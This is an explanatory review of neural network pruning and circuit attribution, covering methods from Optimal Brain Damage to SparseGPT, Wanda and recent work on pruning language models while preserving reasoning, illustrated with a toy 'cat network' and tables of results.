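The hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but they also show that some questions are manageable if one limits the neurons under consideration, such as whether a behaviour survives every possible ablation within a small group. More computing power would not make the answer unique, since even an instant search of the cat network would return both a and b.

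### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A circuit can be useful without being the only one if it recurs across examples of a task and is not needed for everything. Li and Subramani, whose consistency results appeared earlier, also tested how specific circuits are by comparing the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of five other tasks.

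For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the two were nearly the same. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the attribution method. For circuits made of neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. Large components are therefore consistent but not specific, and neurons are the reverse. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that most tasks need. A preliminary test with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B gave much the same result as neurons, so switching to SAE features did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

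The choice of attribution method made a large difference. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined heads and blocks, and 16% of their neurons. By contrast, when Li and Subramani used one of these methods on two different tasks, its circuits shared an average of 56% of their heads and blocks. Which components a method lists as important may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

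Which circuit researchers find also depends on the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's effect varies greatly between inputs, even when they measure it exactly. Fast approximations add further error, so small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable a circuit is, as they would for any other statistical estimate.

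Some neuron circuits are fairly stable, however. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject-verb agreement in copies of the language model Pythia-1B saved at many stages of training. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training. After that, its accuracy changed little, but the circuit kept changing. Two attention heads carried the information from the subject to the verb early on, and a different head did so later.

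The neurons changed less during training. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons that process the subject and kept enough of them to account for at least half of the behaviour. At step 18,000 this took 21 neurons, all of which had been among the 42 needed at step 8,000. Eighteen of the 21 were still in the circuit at the end of training, at step 143,000. This is good evidence that the ranking finds something lasting in the model, but the same method was applied each time, and when either of two neurons is enough, a search that always silences the same one first will always find the other.

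## Why an unimportant neuron is not always safe to prune

If researchers often cannot say which neurons drive a network's decisions, it may seem that they cannot know which ones to remove either. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To prune a network, one has to know which parts it can do without.
2. The parts it can do without are those that drive none of its decisions.
3. Nobody can reliably identify the parts that drive its decisions.
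4. Pruning a network is therefore hard.

There is good evidence that nobody can reliably identify the parts of a network that drive a decision. A neuron can drive many decisions and still be safe to remove. Whether it is safe depends on which other neurons have been removed, so the question only makes sense for sets of neurons. In the cat network, for example, either a or b can be removed, but not both. It also depends on retraining, which may enable the remaining neurons to take over the missing work.

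Pruning also requires less knowledge than the argument implies. An engineer who wants a smaller network needs to find only one set of removable parts, and can check a candidate set by removing it and testing the remaining network. Having many alternative circuits makes explanations ambiguous, but it makes pruning easier because the engineer can keep any one of them.

### Removing the smallest weights

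Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, regardless of what they do. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, showed how much this rule can remove from image networks. They trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights from their existing values. The table shows the results on ImageNet.

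| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

Without retraining, AlexNet could lose only about half of its weights before its accuracy fell. One round of pruning and retraining reduced the network to a fifth of its size, and repeated rounds reduced it to a ninth. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

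Accuracy right after pruning did not always predict accuracy after retraining. Han and colleagues compared two penalties that keep weights small during training. Penalizing the weights' absolute values pushed more weights close to zero and gave better accuracy right after pruning, but penalizing their squares gave better accuracy after retraining.

These results can be consistent with the finding by Chen, Yin and colleagues that most of the largest weights are not among those that do the most damage when removed individually. A rule that ranks single weights badly can still identify a large set that the network can do without, especially if the remaining weights can adapt.

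### Scoring once or after every removal

In the cat network, ranking neurons by a sensible measure can lead us to choose the wrong set. Suppose we want to keep only one of the three neurons, and we rank them by how much the cat score falls when we set each one to zero.

| State of the network | Loss from removing a | Loss from removing b | Loss from removing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three neurons on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
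| a already removed | – | 2 | 1 |

If we score the neurons once and remove the two lowest, we lose a and b. Every picture then scores 1, whether it shows a cat or a lorry, so the network never answers "cat". If we instead remove only a and score the remaining neurons again, b matters more than c, so we remove c. A cat then scores 2 and a lorry scores 0, and the network classifies every picture correctly. Removing neurons together can cause similar losses in trained networks, as it did in Ye's sorting networks.

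Adjusting the remaining network after pruning can reduce the damage further. Neuron c always outputs 1, so adding a constant of 1 to the cat score replaces it exactly. Without this adjustment, a network with only b would miss every cat at the stricter threshold of 2.5.

*Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) makes a similar adjustment between neurons. When the method removes one of two similar neurons, it adds that neuron's outgoing weight to the other's. If the two are exact copies, the output does not change. But Han and colleagues report that the method shrank AlexNet by a factor of only 1.5, with a large loss of accuracy, as one would expect if trained networks contain few exact copies.

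Retraining might even rescue the cat network that kept only c, because it can change the weights that feed c, and c could then learn to detect cats itself. Changing only the weights that come after c would not help, because c would still output the same number for every picture.

Rescoring the neurons after each removal does not always find the best set to prune, because two neurons that cancel each other out both seem important until one is removed. Repeating every ablation after each removal also takes far too much computation in a large network.

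### Estimating the damage from curvature

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, showed how to estimate the damage from deleting a weight without actually deleting it. If we change each weight wᵢ by a small amount δᵢ, the loss L changes by

ΔL = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that gradient changes as weight i changes. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, counting each pair in both orders, and hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. All these second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, H.

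Three simplifications make the formula usable:

- Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so every gradient is zero.
- The higher-order terms are small enough to ignore.
- The weights do not interact, so hᵢⱼ is zero for every pair.

Deleting a weight means changing it by −wᵢ. The predicted damage, which Le Cun and colleagues call the weight's saliency, is therefore

½ hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A small weight can have a higher saliency than a large one if the loss curves steeply enough in its direction. The method deletes the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains the network, and recomputes the saliencies.

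Le Cun and colleagues tested pruning by saliency on a handwritten-digit network with 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency did much less damage than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the saliencies roughly predicted the actual damage for the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the actual damage was larger than predicted, partly because interactions between weights mattered more. With retraining, the network could lose about 60% of its weights and perform almost as well as before.

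They also used the saliencies to find a whole layer they could remove from an earlier, larger network. Removing it increased the squared error on test pictures by 50%, but the network misclassified fewer of them.

Interactions are hard to include because the number of entries in the Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights. Even for this small network, the Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. Le Cun and colleagues call the problem of finding the best set to delete "practically insoluble in the general case".

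Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions and used them to adjust the remaining weights. They named their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. To see how it works, take two weights that both equal 1, with the Hessian

H = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second alone raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. If the second weight rises by x at the same time, the increase is

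½(1 − 1.8x + x²)

This is smallest at x = 0.9, where it equals 0.095. Adjusting the second weight to compensate for the first therefore avoids 81% of the damage.

For any number of weights, the same reasoning gives the damage from deleting weight q and the best change to all the weights:

damage = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

change = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. In the example, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/0.19, which again gives 0.095.

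The example also shows why adding individual scores can give the wrong total. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.9, but Optimal Brain Damage predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rescoring after the adjustment gives the right total. Deleting the first weight adds 0.095, and deleting the second, which has by then risen to 1.9, adds ½ × 1.9² = 1.805, for a total of 1.9. If the interaction were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the effects of the two deletions would nearly cancel, and deleting both would raise the loss by only 0.1.

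Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computes XOR, answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. In their main example, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not restore the right answers. When they trained the network from other starting points, those two methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

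They called it "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to make up for many wrong deletions. The results of Han and colleagues suggest this was too pessimistic for large networks. AlexNet has 61 million weights, while a network with only nine has almost none to spare.

Even the full Hessian would give the wrong answer for the cat network, where small changes in a or b do not affect the score of a cat. If we give each neuron an adjustable strength, the gradient and curvature for a and b are zero, and so is the interaction between them. The formula then predicts that removing both does no damage, but removing them lowers the score by 2. The prediction is wrong because curvature describes only the effect of small changes to the network, and removing a neuron is a large change.

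### Pruning language models without retraining

Retraining a model with billions of weights takes so much computation that newer methods try to avoid it. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, treat each layer as a separate problem. They run a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to obtain the layer's inputs X. They then look for a matrix W′ that contains many zeros but gives nearly the same outputs as the original weights W, by minimising

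‖WX − W′X‖²

This error is quadratic in the weights, so the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon are exact for it. But each output neuron loses different weights and so needs its own inverse Hessian. SparseGPT goes through the inputs in a fixed order and, after deleting a weight, adjusts only the weights that come later. This lets all the output neurons share one series of inverse Hessians, but it leaves fewer weights to compensate for each deletion.

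In less than 4.5 hours, SparseGPT deleted 50% to 60% of the 175 billion weights in OPT-175B with little loss of accuracy. Magnitude pruning without retraining preserved the model's accuracy only when it deleted up to 10% of the weights, and the model collapsed when it deleted more than 30%.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain why size alone is a poor guide here. Large language models have a few internal values that are about 100 times larger than the rest. If a neuron multiplies an input of 100 by a weight of 0.1 and an input of 1 by a weight of 2, the smaller weight contributes 10 and the larger one only 2. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight. Their method, Wanda, instead scores the weight from input j to output i by

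|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ measures the size of the input over the calibration text. It deletes the lowest-scoring weights of each output neuron and leaves the others unchanged. SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's if one ignores the interactions between inputs, so Wanda is close in spirit to Optimal Brain Damage.

The table compares the methods after each deleted half of the weights, without retraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks.

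| Method | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-7B accuracy | LLaMA-65B perplexity | LLaMA-65B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no pruning | 5.68 | 60.0% | 3.56 | 67.0% |
| magnitude | 17.29 | 46.9% | 5.90 | 62.7% |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 54.9% | 4.57 | 66.3% |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 54.2% | 4.57 | 66.7% |

Wanda did about as well as SparseGPT, even though it ignores interactions and doesn't adjust the remaining weights. Computing its scores for LLaMA-7B took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Even magnitude pruning improved, with perplexity falling from 17.29 to 8.86, when Sun and colleagues compared only weights that share an input, because differences in input size then no longer affected the comparison.

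Adjustment matters more when more of the network is pruned. At 50% pruning it brought Wanda no benefit, but at 70% it reduced the perplexity of LLaMA-7B from 84.50 to 29.65, which is still far worse than the original 5.68. Retraining also helped, reducing the half-pruned model's perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98.

### Removing whole neurons

Unstructured pruning leaves zeros scattered through a matrix, and ordinary hardware still spends time multiplying by them. Some Nvidia chips can skip zeros if at most two of every four consecutive weights are nonzero. LLaMA-7B ran 1.24 times as fast with this pattern, but pruning it this way with Wanda raised its perplexity to 11.53. When Wanda removed half of LLaMA-65B's weights without following the pattern, the model was still more accurate than the unpruned LLaMA-30B (66.7% against 65.4%). Its accuracy fell to 62.8% when the pattern was required.

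Structured pruning leaves a smaller, ordinary network that needs no special chips. It is harder than unstructured pruning because deleting a neuron deletes all its weights, including any that the network needs. Frantar and Alistarh note that unstructured pruning can easily delete 90% of the weights in ResNet-50. With structured pruning, it is difficult to remove more than half of the network without losing accuracy, even with extensive retraining.

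*S³* (2026) extends the two older methods to blocks of weights, such as all the weights of one neuron. The block version of Optimal Brain Damage adds up the saliencies of the individual weights. For Optimal Brain Surgeon, the damage from deleting block B is

½ wᵀ([H⁻¹]_B)⁻¹w

where w lists the weights in the block and [H⁻¹]_B is the part of the inverse Hessian that belongs to them. If the two weights in the earlier example form one block, the sum of saliencies is 1, while this formula gives the correct 1.9. It therefore accounts for interactions within a neuron, but adding up the scores of several neurons would still ignore the interactions between them.

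Pruning by cruder scores can do serious damage at this level. Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, removed 30% of the MLP neurons from every layer of Qwen2.5-3B, using a score that combined the size of a neuron's weights with its average activation. Another AI model's rating of the answers for correctness and relevance fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Training the pruned model to imitate a larger one and then storing its weights at lower precision raised the rating to 0.73. The rating for how well the answers followed the prompt did not recover and ended at 0.30, compared with 0.67 for the original model.

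### Scoring pairs of neurons

Two methods from 2026 estimate what it costs to remove units together. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, start from the fact that an MLP block adds a vector aᵢuᵢ to the residual stream for each neuron. Deleting a set of neurons removes the sum of their vectors. The average squared size of that sum is

Σ Qᵢᵢ + Σ Qᵢⱼ, with Qᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · uⱼ) × the average of aᵢaⱼ

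where the second sum runs over pairs of different neurons in the set, in both orders. Suppose two neurons always have an activation of 1 and their output vectors have length 1. Deleting either one costs 1. If the vectors are identical, deleting both costs 4, and if they are opposite, deleting both costs nothing.

The method, CASP, deletes the neuron with the lowest cost. It then adds 2Qᵢⱼ, which can be negative, to the cost of each remaining neuron i, where j is the deleted neuron, and repeats. CASP does not always find the best set of neurons to delete, because finding it is NP-hard even when Q is fully known. Pruning would therefore remain hard in this sense even if we understood every neuron perfectly.

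In most layers of LLaMA2-7B, entries for pairs of neurons made up more than 60% of the sum of the absolute values in Q. That figure exaggerates the pairs' importance, because a layer with 10,000 neurons has nearly 10,000 pair entries for every single-neuron entry, and positive and negative entries can cancel. Leaving the pairs out and measuring the effect is a better test.

| Version of the method | Perplexity at 30% pruning | Accuracy at 30% | Perplexity at 50% pruning | Accuracy at 50% |
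|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 9.73 | 54.9% | 18.18 | 44.9% |
| without pairs | 10.40 | 52.1% | 22.94 | 40.9% |
| same share from every layer | 11.45 | 41.1% | 58.81 | 34.0% |

The intact model has a perplexity of 6.94 and an accuracy of 61.4%. Including pairs helped, particularly at 50% pruning, although on a second collection of text, leaving them out gave slightly lower perplexity at 30%. Choosing how much to remove from each layer mattered more than including pairs. Xu and colleagues base that choice on how strongly the model's output depends on each layer, so they need some information about importance, but only for whole layers.

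CASP accounts only for interactions within a layer. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates them across the whole model, for both attention heads and groups of MLP neurons. It ablates each unit once and records how the scores of the possible next words change. If two units change the scores in similar ways, it predicts that removing both will do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. If the changes are opposite, it predicts less damage than that sum. In Llama 3.1 8B, 768 ablations are enough to estimate the damage from removing each of 294,528 pairs.

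With 30% of the prunable weights removed and no retraining, CoCurve's version of this model averaged 49.0% on 12 tasks, compared with 48.0% for the best rival method and 65.2% for the intact model. CoCurve scored 2.0 points higher at 20% pruning and 1.4 points higher at 30% than the same approach without pair costs. These gains are modest next to the 16.2 points the model still lost at 30% pruning.

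Another experiment shows more directly that a low individual score does not make a unit safe to remove. Gong and colleagues looked for units that seem unimportant individually but interact strongly with others, and found 87 among the 768. In five models, they removed a set of such units together. For comparison, they removed an equal number of units of the same types and sizes, with similar individual scores but weak interactions. Removing the strongly interacting units gave worse results in 19 of 20 task groups, by up to 23.7 points.

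CoCurve would still fail on the cat network. Ablating a or b alone changes nothing, so the estimated damage from removing both is zero, and the method would remove them and keep c. CASP can do better because it measures a + b before the sum reaches the function that levels off. Suppose the next layer receives a + b and c as separate inputs, and every calibration picture shows a cat. Each neuron then has a damage score of 1 at first. After CASP removes a, the score for b rises to 3 while the score for c stays at 1, so CASP removes c next. But if only one picture in ten shows a cat, a and b start at 0.1 each, and removing a raises the score for b only to 0.3. Since c still scores 1, CASP would then remove b and keep c.

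### Testing the pruned network

Since any of these estimates can miss the loss from removing neurons together, the surest check is to remove the whole set and test the network. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent search for neurons to remove from a small mathematics model. The agent could examine the model's weights and test up to 50 candidate changes in each run. It found sets of 12.5% to 15% of the MLP neurons whose removal barely lowered the model's score on hidden test problems. Standard pruning that took an equal share from every layer failed at every share the researchers tried.

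The agent's insight into the model may not have been essential. On a second task, classifying comments by emotion, an ordinary search program with the same limit on tests removed 15.9% of the neurons, while the agent's successful runs removed between 14% and 21.4%.

However, a test can detect damage only to the abilities it measures. In the mathematics task, the score measured how closely an answer's notation matched a reference solution, and the agent's largest set of deletions reduced the share of correct solutions. Average accuracy can also hide damage, as it did when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit from their scene network. Anyone who needs that network to recognise youth hostels has to check its accuracy on them with the unit switched off before deleting the unit.

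## Pruning by attribution scores, and explaining pruned networks

Deleting the neurons with the lowest attribution scores is an obvious way to prune a network. People have also hoped that pruning would help with explanation, since a network with fewer parts should be easier to explain. As early as 1988, Mozer and Smolensky pursued both aims in *Skeletonization*. They deleted the least relevant units from small networks and tried to read the remaining "skeleton" as a few simple rules.

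### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the damage from removing it:

ρᵢ = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

They did not trust the size of a unit's outgoing weights. Large weights can cancel each other out or feed units that are already near their limit. A unit with large weights may also have a nearly constant activation, as neuron c does, and then a constant could replace it.

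To avoid a separate pass through the training data for every unit, they imagined multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient αᵢ, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is off. The slope of the error E at αᵢ = 1 then gives an estimate:

ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ

This score is the unit's activation times the gradient of the error, with the sign reversed, so one of the first pruning scores was also one of the simplest attribution scores.

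The relevance estimate depends heavily on the error measure. In one test, a network with two hidden units learned to answer "yes" when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, and the other learned the exception. With the absolute error, the rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the usual choice for training, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The squared error is almost flat when an output is nearly correct, and the network learned the exception last, so only the exception still had enough error to affect the scores.

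The full method trains the network, deletes the unit with the lowest relevance, and repeats both steps. In another test, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound trains using seven features, and either of two pairs of features was enough. Skeletonization reduced the inputs to one of these pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random deletion would succeed 9.5% of the time. Starting with spare units also helped learning on a small logic task, where networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs, while those trimmed from eight units to four never failed.

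### Pruning by relevance

Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, applied the idea to large image networks, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score the filters:

1. Run a few reference pictures through the network.
2. For each picture, give the correct class a relevance of 1 and pass it backwards, dividing it only among positive contributions.
3. Add up the relevance that each filter receives.
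4. Delete the lowest-scoring 5% of filters, retrain if possible, and repeat.

Starting from 1 instead of the class score gives each reference picture the same influence, even if the network is unsure about some of them.

Yeom and colleagues adapted ImageNet-trained networks to smaller tasks and compared LRP with three other scores. The table shows accuracy after pruning with retraining.

| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | Activation times gradient | LRP |
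|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, types of scene | 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50, types of scene | 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 96.3% | 98.0% |

LRP was best in every row, but the comparison slightly favors it because the methods removed equal numbers of filters but different amounts of computation. On the scene task, the VGG-16 network pruned by LRP needed 49% more operations than the one pruned by activation times gradient.

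LRP helped most when there was too little data to retrain. In one experiment, repeated 20 times, Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, removed the outputs for the other 997, and pruned the network using ten pictures per class. LRP's largest leads over weight size were 27.1 percentage points in VGG-16, 48.3 in ResNet-18 and 30.2 in ResNet-50. Its largest leads over activation times gradient were 9.6, 61.8 and 51.8 points. In a second experiment, with ten pictures of cats and ten of dogs, accuracy stayed close to 100% through most of the pruning.

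Attribution should be most useful when a network is pruned to recognize only a few of its classes. A network trained on 1,000 classes contains many filters that are irrelevant to any three of them, and the size of a filter's weights doesn't depend on which three the user wants. After retraining, the choice of score matters less because the remaining filters can adapt.

A score can work well for pruning without identifying the most important neurons. In toy networks with 3,000 hidden neurons, Yeom and colleagues removed 1,000 by either LRP or weight size, and both methods preserved the network's behaviour on the training data well. But the top 250 neurons by LRP and the top 250 by weight size overlapped by only 8.3%, 8.6% and 23.2% on the three tasks, while two random sets of 250 would overlap by 8.3% on average.

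LRP pruning also depends on how a network is built, because LRP does. Yeom and colleagues had to rewrite their ResNets in an equivalent form before applying it. Suppose we want to keep only one of the cat network's three neurons, a, b and c, and use a picture of a cat as the reference. In the version with the extra neuron r, c gets all the relevance, even after we remove a. The method therefore removes b too, and the network never answers "cat". In the version with p and q, a and b get 0.4 each and c gets 0.2, so the method removes c first and the pruned network works.

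Yeom and colleagues used only one LRP rule and left open whether another would prune better. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (Sheth, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hatefi and colleagues took up this question in 2024, optimising attribution methods to prune image networks and vision transformers. In 2025, Hatefi and colleagues extended the approach to language models, where they also used it to find circuits and correct particular behaviours.

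### Counting votes for each class

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and their colleagues wanted networks small enough for a spacecraft's computer and easy enough to check before launch. *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained AlexNet to sort pictures from a Mars rover into five classes, such as "drill hole" and "distant landscape". They used integrated gradients with a zero baseline to calculate how much each neuron near the output raised or lowered the network's score for each class.

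They averaged these contributions separately for each true class, because a neuron that raises the vote for "drill hole" is helpful on pictures of drill holes but harmful on pictures of the sun, and a single average would hide the difference. To rank neurons overall, they measured how much each one reduced the loss. This measure gives a neuron more credit for raising the correct vote when the network is unsure than when it is already 95% confident.

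The class scores identified neurons that the network needed. When Lundstrom and colleagues silenced the 400 neurons in one layer that contributed most to "drill hole", accuracy on drill holes fell to zero, while accuracy on the other four classes was unaffected. Most neurons in the top 5% for one class were not in the top 5% for any other.

The evidence for pruning is weaker. Lundstrom and colleagues removed 95% of the neurons in three layers, which cut the network from 58 million parameters to about 4 million and reduced its accuracy from 91.6% to 56.7%. Retraining restored accuracy to 88.9%. They also report 95.3% for the retrained network on test pictures, and don't explain the difference. They compared their ranking only with random order and with the reverse ranking, and only before retraining. A network that kept a random 5% of those neurons might have recovered as well after retraining,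 since AlexNet is far larger than a task with five classes and 1,132 training pictures requires.

### Better scores and better pruning

Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, provide a more direct test of whether a better attribution score improves pruning. Because a gradient describes only small changes, their method shrinks a neuron's weights W towards zero in steps, multiplying them by a number μ slightly below 1 each time. At every step it multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the gradient, and it adds up the results:

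score = Σₛ ‖μˢW‖ · ‖∇F(μˢW)‖

where F is the network's output and ∇F its gradient with respect to the neuron's weights. The score can therefore reveal a neuron whose gradient is small at first but grows as the neuron shrinks. The table shows the accuracy of a small ResNet on ten classes of pictures after pruning without retraining. The unpruned network scored 93.5%, and guessing would give 10%.

| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
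|---|---|---|---|
| weight size | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| gradient | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| weight size times gradient | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| SInGE | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

At 75%, the extra steps hardly improved on weight size times gradient, but at 90% the network worked with them and was useless without them. SInGE would still give a and b a score of zero at first, but it recalculates the scores after each removal, so it would not remove b after removing a.

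Attribution scores are not always the best way to choose what to prune. Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, scored whole layers by activation times gradient, ignoring the sign, and switched off the lowest 5%. In four of the five object detectors in their main results, switching off the layers with the smallest total weights instead preserved accuracy better. The differences were small, at most 0.007 on a measure where the unpruned detectors scored about 0.15.

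Shukla and Tapas nevertheless favour attribution, partly because some of the detectors ran faster. But their method sets weights to zero without removing any operations, so the speed measurements are weak evidence. Both scores also add up values over a whole layer, which makes small layers look unimportant whatever they do.

### Preserving a language model's reasoning

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether attribution can protect a language model's ability to reason. Sheth and colleagues report that it can. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), masks one attention head at a time on a sample of reasoning problems and measures how much the loss rises. It converts these increases into importance factors between 1 and 10, multiplies the size of each weight by the factor for its head, and deletes the weights with the lowest products. CAP gives every MLP weight the average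 factor of the heads in the same layer, without testing the MLP neurons themselves.

The table compares CAP with Wanda, the pruning method based on weight and input size, in Llama 3 8B.

| Weights removed | Method | Maths problems | Yes/no questions | Science questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.2 |
| 10% | Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.4 |
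| 10% | CAP | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.4 |
| 20% | Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.7 |
| 20% | CAP | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.6 |
| 50% | Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| 50% | CAP | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

Including a second model, Mistral 7B, CAP did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons at 10% and 20% pruning, but most of the gains in Mistral were under one point. Wanda's accuracy on maths problems was 12.6 points higher with 20% of the weights removed than with 10%, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. The test counted an answer only if the last line had the required format. An accuracy of 6.9% on yes/no questions is far below guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. CAP looks promising for light pruning, but the evidence is not strong.

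Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, also scored attention heads by the rise in loss after ablation, but examined which tokens the loss should cover. A model that reasons in writing usually states the answer before giving it formally, so the formal answer is almost certain by then. In the four models Mishra tested, the loss on the answer tokens was at most 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6%. When heads were scored by this loss in the two models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, a single head received over 96% of the total importance, and the order of the rest was nearly arbitrary.

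To see whether this affects pruning, Mishra ranked the heads by either the answer tokens or the reasoning tokens and deleted the lowest-ranked ones. The number deleted was enough to roughly halve the model's accuracy on maths problems when the heads were ranked by reasoning tokens. It was 40 of 336 heads in one of the two smaller models and 44 of 336 in the other.

| Model | Runs | Accuracy lost by scoring the answer (points) | 95% interval |
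|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The drop in performance is clear in the smaller models but unclear in the larger ones. Near-certainty about the answer may not fully explain it. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the written reasoning removed, which made the answer much harder to predict. Pruning by these scores was just as harmful, lowering performance by 27.6 and 35.9 points in the smaller models. Preserving the reasoning seems to require scoring the reasoning itself.

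Mishra also tested MLP neurons in the first model. Ablating a single neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, while disturbances the size of rounding errors changed it by about 0.0001. Two halves of the data gave almost unrelated rankings of single neurons, with a correlation of 0.06. The correlation was 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. Mishra concludes that importance for reasoning cannot be localised to groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

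The reason given is that individual effects cancel out. Ablating a group of 100 raised the loss in 45 of 50 cases, although the sum of the individual effects was negative every time. This argument is less convincing because each sum adds up 100 measurements that are individually too small to distinguish from rounding error. A small systematic error in each measurement could also make all 50 sums negative.

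The limit of 100 applies to typical neurons and their effect on written mathematical reasoning. It allows for exceptions, and Arora and colleagues could often change a model's answer to a two-step question by adjusting one well-chosen neuron. Even in Mishra's experiments, scores that were unreliable for single neurons were useful for selecting groups. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by at most 0.085.

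The two studies conflict much less than their titles suggest. Mishra checked CAP's scoring and found that it avoids the problematic target, an answer that follows the model's own reasoning. CAP also scores whole heads, which are large enough to measure reliably. Mishra's results support the general idea behind CAP. After 40 deletions, the first model kept about half its original accuracy when heads were ranked using reasoning tokens, but its accuracy fell to about 1% when they were ranked by the size of their weights. Both studies found that perplexity can be a poor guide to reasoning accuracy.

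Sheth and colleagues blame CAP's collapse at 50% pruning on its crude treatment of MLP layers, and suggest measuring individual neurons. But if Mishra is right, measurements of individual neurons would be mostly noise, and it would be better to measure groups of about 100.

### Whether pruning makes a network easier to explain

Mozer and Smolensky's train example shows a basic problem with explaining a network by pruning it. The pruned network used two features, but the original had used nearly all seven. A rule based on the pruned network correctly describes how to do the task, but not how the original network did it.

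*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) found that pruning did not make ResNet-50 easier to understand, as measured by the number of units that match a concept people recognise. That number, and the number of concepts matched, stayed the same until more than 90% of the parameters had been removed, and began to fall only when accuracy did.

Heavy pruning did not make the units less interpretable or increase the number that were interpretable. Evidently, the surplus weights were not the reason the other units were hard to interpret.

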